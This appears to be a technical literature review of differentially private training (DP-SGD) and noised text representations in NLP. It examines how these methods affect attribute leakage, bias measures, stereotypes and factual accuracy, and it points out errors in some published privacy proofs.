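Developers can protect writers' privacy without changing the text by adding noise to the updates during training, or to a finished model's hidden states before sharing them. Noise on hidden states usually makes a person's gender or age harder for a probe to detect, although two of the three main studies overstate the privacy it guarantees. The effect of noisy training on bias is less clear. Studies report different results, partly because they use different measures, and they measure bias almost entirely in model outputs.

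### How DP-SGD works

A gradient describes how a model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, as Islam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?*, describe it, adds two operations:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example.
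2. Clip it, which means shortening it to length C if it is longer than that: ĝᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the number of examples and update the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a batch has four examples, and C = 1. Three examples from a common group have the gradient (0.6, 0), and one from a rare group has the gradient (0, 4). Ordinary training would use the average, (0.45, 1). DP-SGD clips the rare example's gradient to (0, 1), so the sum is (1.8, 1). With σ = 0.5, the noise might be (0.2, −0.6), which gives a sum of (2.0, 0.4) and an average of (0.5, 0.1). At a learning rate of 0.1, the second parameter moves by 0.01 instead of 0.1. Clipping alone would reduce the step to 0.025, and this draw of noise reduces it further to 0.01.

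Clipping is necessary because a single unusual example could otherwise change the model by any amount, and no fixed level of noise could hide that. The resulting guarantee is the standard one with a small allowance, δ, added to the upper bound on each probability. Every update uses some of the privacy budget, and the total used grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates.

Private training can reduce a model's accuracy on rare groups in two ways. The model often predicts their examples poorly, so their gradients are large and clipping shortens them more. The noise is also the same size whether a batch contains one example from a group or a hundred, so it can outweigh a smaller group's contribution. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (Matzken, Eger and Habernal, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which classifiers for four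 tasks did worse on underrepresented groups, and attributes this to clipping.

### Noise on a shared hidden state

DP-SGD protects the people whose texts are in a model's training data, but not someone who later runs a new text through the model and shares the hidden state. For example, a phone might compute a hidden state and send it to a server that classifies the text's topic. Anyone who intercepts the hidden state could use a probe to predict the writer's gender.

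*Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) studies this kind of attack. It freezes the main model's parameters and then trains a new attacking classifier from scratch, because testing only against the adversary used in training risks overestimating privacy.

Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, protect a hidden state h by sharing

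h̃ = h / ‖h‖₁ + ℓ,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Each coordinate of the noise ℓ comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε, which is also the noise's average absolute size. After the division, the coordinates of any two hidden states differ by at most 2 in total. The noise density changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/2) for each unit of difference, so the odds of any output change by at most exp(ε).

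Two other studies added too little noise. Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, and Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022), in *You Are What You Write*, rescaled each hidden state so that its coordinates ran from 0 to 1, then added noise with scale 1/ε. That scale would be enough if two hidden states could differ by at most 1 in total, but the rescaling only limits the difference in each coordinate to 1. The vectors (0, 1, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in every coordinate, for a total of 768 in BERT-base.

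Maheshwari and colleagues found this error in Lyu and colleagues' proof and in an earlier paper by Plant and colleagues, and showed that the stated ε must be multiplied by the number of dimensions. For BERT-base, Lyu and colleagues' budget of 0.05 becomes 38.4, and Plant and colleagues' budget of 0.1 becomes 76.8. These values give practically no formal protection. The probe results can still show how much information a particular attacker recovered, because they don't depend on the proof.

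| Study | What the probe predicts | Measure | Without noise | With noise | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | blog authors' gender and age, averaged | accuracy | 66.1% | 50.3% | 53.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Trustpilot reviewers' gender and age, averaged | accuracy | 65.3% | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| Plant and colleagues | Trustpilot reviewers' gender | F1 | 73.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
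| Plant and colleagues | Trustpilot reviewers' age | F1 | 74.6 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | gender of the person in a biography | accuracy | 75.9% | 62.2% | not reported |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | dialect of a tweet, as a stand-in for race | accuracy | 86.6% | 66.3% | 50.0% |

On Trustpilot, Lyu and colleagues' probe was only 1.7 points better than guessing before they added any noise, so there was little leakage to prevent. Their blog result shows a larger effect but is hard to reconcile with the noise they describe. At ε = 0.05, the noise has an average size of 20, while the coordinates lie between 0 and 1. Even the best possible classifier using all 768 coordinates would choose correctly between two equally common topics only about three times in four. Yet they report 96.7% accuracy on ten topics, almost the same as the 97.1% without noise. The experiments probably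 used less noise than the paper describes.

Plant and colleagues found that the probe's F1 scores on English reviews were the same, 37.5 for gender and 44.9 for age, under most of the protection methods they tried. A classifier that gives every review the same label would get exactly these scores if the largest groups made up 53.7% and 59.9% of the reviews. The probe had stopped distinguishing between authors, either because the information was no longer usable or because the probe failed to train. Under the same noise, a probe on ALBERT still reached an F1 of 64.6 for gender.

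Maheshwari and colleagues provide the most reliable evidence, because their privacy proof is correct and they also measured description length. For the biographies, encoding the gender labels using the model's vectors took 66% as many bits as it would with uninformative vectors. Noise raised this to 91%. Adding adversarial training against a gender classifier raised it to 97% and lowered the probe's accuracy to 56.9%. Adversarial training without noise left the accuracy at 69.5%, and on tweets it gave no protection.

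The noise also makes the model worse at identifying occupations. At ε = 8, the model identified 64.8% of occupations and the probe identified gender with 56.0% accuracy. At ε = 16, the figures were 77.8% and 60.3%. The formal guarantee at ε = 16 allows the odds of an output to change by a factor of almost nine million, so it doesn't explain why the probe did so badly. A stronger attacker might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes one such attack, which estimates and removes Gaussian noise before reconstructing a text from its vector, without needing clean vectors to learn from.

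### Toxicity classifiers trained with DP-SGD

Islam and colleagues tested whether private training made a toxic-comment classifier worse on comments that mention particular groups. They fine-tuned BERT-base on two datasets, Jigsaw and UCBerkeley, with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9.

Their main measures use AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments about the same group. One variant compares harmless comments about a group with toxic comments about others, and a second compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about others. The table shows how much subgroup AUC fell between ordinary training and training at ε = 0.5.

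| Group mentioned | Jigsaw: training comments | Jigsaw: fall in AUC | UCBerkeley: training comments | UCBerkeley: fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,562 | 0.097 | 3,157 | 0.081 |
| Women | 7,589 | 0.079 | 7,157 | 0.067 |
| White people | 5,119 | 0.063 | 2,337 | 0.057 |
| Black people | 3,270 | 0.081 | 3,671 | 0.036 |
| Asian people | 640 | 0.016 | 1,038 | 0.069 |
| Transgender people | 445 | 0.008 | 1,126 | 0.033 |

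Islam and colleagues conclude that private training increases bias, but most of the change seems to be a general loss of accuracy. AUC over all comments fell by 0.074 on Jigsaw and 0.065 on UCBerkeley, while the average fall for the six groups was 0.057 on both datasets.

On Jigsaw, the two rarest groups lost the least performance, which also doesn't fit the idea that rare groups suffer most. However, the test set had only 26 toxic comments about transgender people and 21 about Asian people. The AUC gap between comments about men and comments about transgender people narrowed from 0.098 to 0.010 on Jigsaw but widened from 0.056 to 0.103 on UCBerkeley.

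Other measures gave different results for the same models. Equality of odds compares a group's true and false positive rates with everyone else's, and a score of 1 means no difference. For comments about Black people on Jigsaw, the score rose from 0.777 without privacy noise to 0.901 at ε = 0.5. Islam and colleagues explain that this apparent improvement arose because the classifier missed more toxic comments in every group, which left less room for differences. On UCBerkeley, the classifier caught 62.3% of toxic comments without privacy noise and 37.1% at ε = 0.5.

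Demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier labels comments about different groups as toxic, worsened by two to three points on Jigsaw and improved by four to eleven points on UCBerkeley. Private training made the Jigsaw classifier label more comments as toxic and the UCBerkeley classifier label fewer. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of comments in the two datasets.

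### Stereotypes in private language models

Matzken and colleagues trained GPT-2-medium further on text from books, with and without DP-SGD. They also tried two debiasing methods, gender-swapped text and extra dropout, alone and combined with private training. They don't state the privacy budget in their main description of the training.

The researchers used three tests of stereotypes. StereoSet measures how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than an anti-stereotypical one. BEC-Pro measures how often it rates "This man is a carpenter" as more likely than the same sentence about a woman. On both tests, 50% means no preference. SEAT compares how closely the model's sentence vectors associate men and women with topics such as career and family, and a score of zero means no difference. It is one of the few measures in this research that use internal vectors.

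| Model | SEAT | StereoSet | BEC-Pro | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.1 | 66.2% | 43.7% | not reported |
| Ordinary further training | 0.2 | 66.5% | 59.1% | 17.8 |
| Gender-swapped text | 0.3 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 18.0 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1 | 66.2% | 43.6% | 91.2 |
| DP-SGD and gender-swapped text | 0.1 | 66.1% | 43.7% | 34.4 |

Matzken and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD has little or no effect on bias. But the private model's scores are nearly identical to the original GPT-2's, so the training may have barely changed the model. Private training used the same learning rate and number of passes through the text as ordinary training, but its batches were 16 times larger, so it made about a sixteenth as many updates. Ordinary training with equally few updates would show whether the privacy noise made any difference.

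The paper also reports that combining private training with gender-swapped text improved privacy. An attacker trying to identify the model's training texts found 2.9% of them, compared with 5.7% after DP-SGD alone and 6.0% after ordinary training. But the attacker's threshold allowed up to 10% false positives, so even 6.0% may be no better than guessing.

Arnold, Gröbner and Schreiner (2024), in *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training*, used word-level privatization instead of DP-SGD. They trained BERT models from scratch on web text, one on the original text and others on versions privatized at ε = 10 and ε = 5. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotype.

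| Test | Original text | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word: average | 60.5% | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| StereoSet, choosing a word: gender | 62.0% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| StereoSet, choosing a word: religion | 59.0% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 52.3% | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs: race | 52.3% | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs: sexuality | 67.9% | 61.9% | 51.2% |

Bias on StereoSet fell on average, but not for every group, and results on CrowS-Pairs were mixed. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The religion scores on StereoSet are consistent with a set of only 78 examples, in which case the rise from 59.0% to 65.4% is a difference of five answers.

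The models also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for masked-word models, rose from 94 to 503 at ε = 10 and 2,056 at ε = 5. A model this poor may not reliably assign higher probability to one word than another, which would push its stereotype scores towards 50%. StereoSet can test this because it also includes unrelated choices, such as "banana" to describe a housekeeper. If a model no longer rates sensible words as more likely than unrelated ones, a lower stereotype score is weak evidence that it is less biased.

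### Why the studies disagree

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. Islam and colleagues' AUC scores measure how accurately a classifier handles text about a group, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test how consistently a model prefers stereotypes. A model that gets worse at everything therefore counts as more biased by AUC but tends to count as less biased on the other two. Even within Islam and colleagues' study, AUC and equality of odds often moved in opposite directions for the same models.

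The choice of measure can't fully explain why the results differ, because the studies also differ in where they add the noise and how much they train. Arnold and colleagues changed the words of the entire pretraining text, whereas Matzken and colleagues made a limited number of private updates to a pretrained model. The effect on bias also depends on the baseline. On BEC-Pro, DP-SGD looks neutral compared with the original GPT-2, but it looks helpful compared with ordinary further training, which turned a preference for women into a larger preference for men.

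Noise on hidden states can also affect fairness by hiding a trait that a classifier would otherwise use. In Maheshwari and colleagues' experiments on biographies, noise lowered the typical gap between men and women in recognising occupations from 15.9 to 13.9 points, and adding adversarial training lowered it to 11.0. On tweets, noise reduced the gap between dialects from 26.3 to 21.2 points. Adversarial training alone reduced it to 5.0 and the combination to 1.8, so most of the improvement on tweets came from adversarial training.

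A better test of DP-SGD would compare a private model with an equally accurate ordinary model, for example one stopped early in training. Any remaining difference between groups would be easier to attribute to clipping or noise.

### Flatter predictions and false facts

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied another effect of private training on outputs. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles from their titles. An automatic checker split the generated articles into separate claims and compared them with the real articles.

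For articles about AI, the checker found support for 37.7% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. For science articles, the figures were 56.1%, 53.6% and 53.5%. Every drop was statistically significant except the one for AI articles at ε = 16. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

The researchers then measured how widely each model spread its predictions for the next token, partly by counting the fewest tokens that together had 90% of the probability. Private models needed more tokens to reach 90%, and the number grew as the privacy budget became stricter. A flatter distribution gives wrong words more chances to appear, but it doesn't necessarily change which word is most likely. The ranking of tokens stayed much the same on text from GPT-J's original training data but changed on new articles, which is where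 false claims increased.

Matzken and colleagues may have found so little change in stereotypes partly because GPT-2 had learned its stereotypes before private training began. StereoSet's stereotype score also depends only on which sentence is more likely, so it will stay the same if private fine-tuning flattens predictions without changing their order.

Private pretraining had a larger effect on facts. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD at ε = 2, got 39.5% of claims right on the science articles, while Gemma 3 1B got 50.4%. GPT-2 XL got 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mix as VaultGemma, got 50.3%, but it is twice the size. These comparisons can't fully isolate the effect of privacy.

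Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each appeared. Without privacy noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts at any frequency they tried. Private training may therefore affect rare associations, including some stereotypes, much more than common patterns of grammar.

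### Probing a DP-SGD model layer by layer

No published study appears to probe a DP-SGD model layer by layer for linguistic or social properties. The closest is by Arnold and colleagues, who probed a BERT trained on privatized Wikipedia, but there the noise was added to the words rather than the gradients. The hidden-state studies probe only the encoder's output vector, and nearly all the other studies measure expressed bias, which may differ from what the layers encode.

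Probing the classifiers from Islam and colleagues wouldn't fill this gap. Islam and colleagues trained only BERT's final layer and the parts above it and froze everything else, so layers 1 to 11 are identical in the private and ordinary models, and only layer 12 could differ.

A more informative experiment would train several BERT models from scratch on the same text, with different starting weights for each of these conditions:

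- ordinary training
- DP-SGD at several budgets
- clipping without noise
- noise without clipping
- ordinary training that stops when word prediction is as poor as in a DP-SGD model

Training one model with clipping but no noise, and another with noise but no clipping, would show which operation causes the damage, although neither model would have a useful privacy guarantee. Comparing privately trained models with the early-stopped ones would show whether private training removes particular kinds of information or just leaves a model undertrained.

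Researchers could then probe every layer for parts of speech, dependencies, author attributes and described gender, and report selectivity and description length. They would need to apply the usual controls for topic and repeated authors to the author data, and to remove gendered words from some of the biographies. Running the toxicity and stereotype tests on the same models would show whether changes in encoded bias accompany changes in outputs.

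Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that parts of speech and pronouns should remain easy to decode because they are so frequent, while the link between gender and a rare occupation should weaken even at much larger privacy budgets. An easier first step would be to probe VaultGemma and the ordinary Gemma models, whose weights are already public, though differences in size and training data would again make the cause of any gap uncertain.
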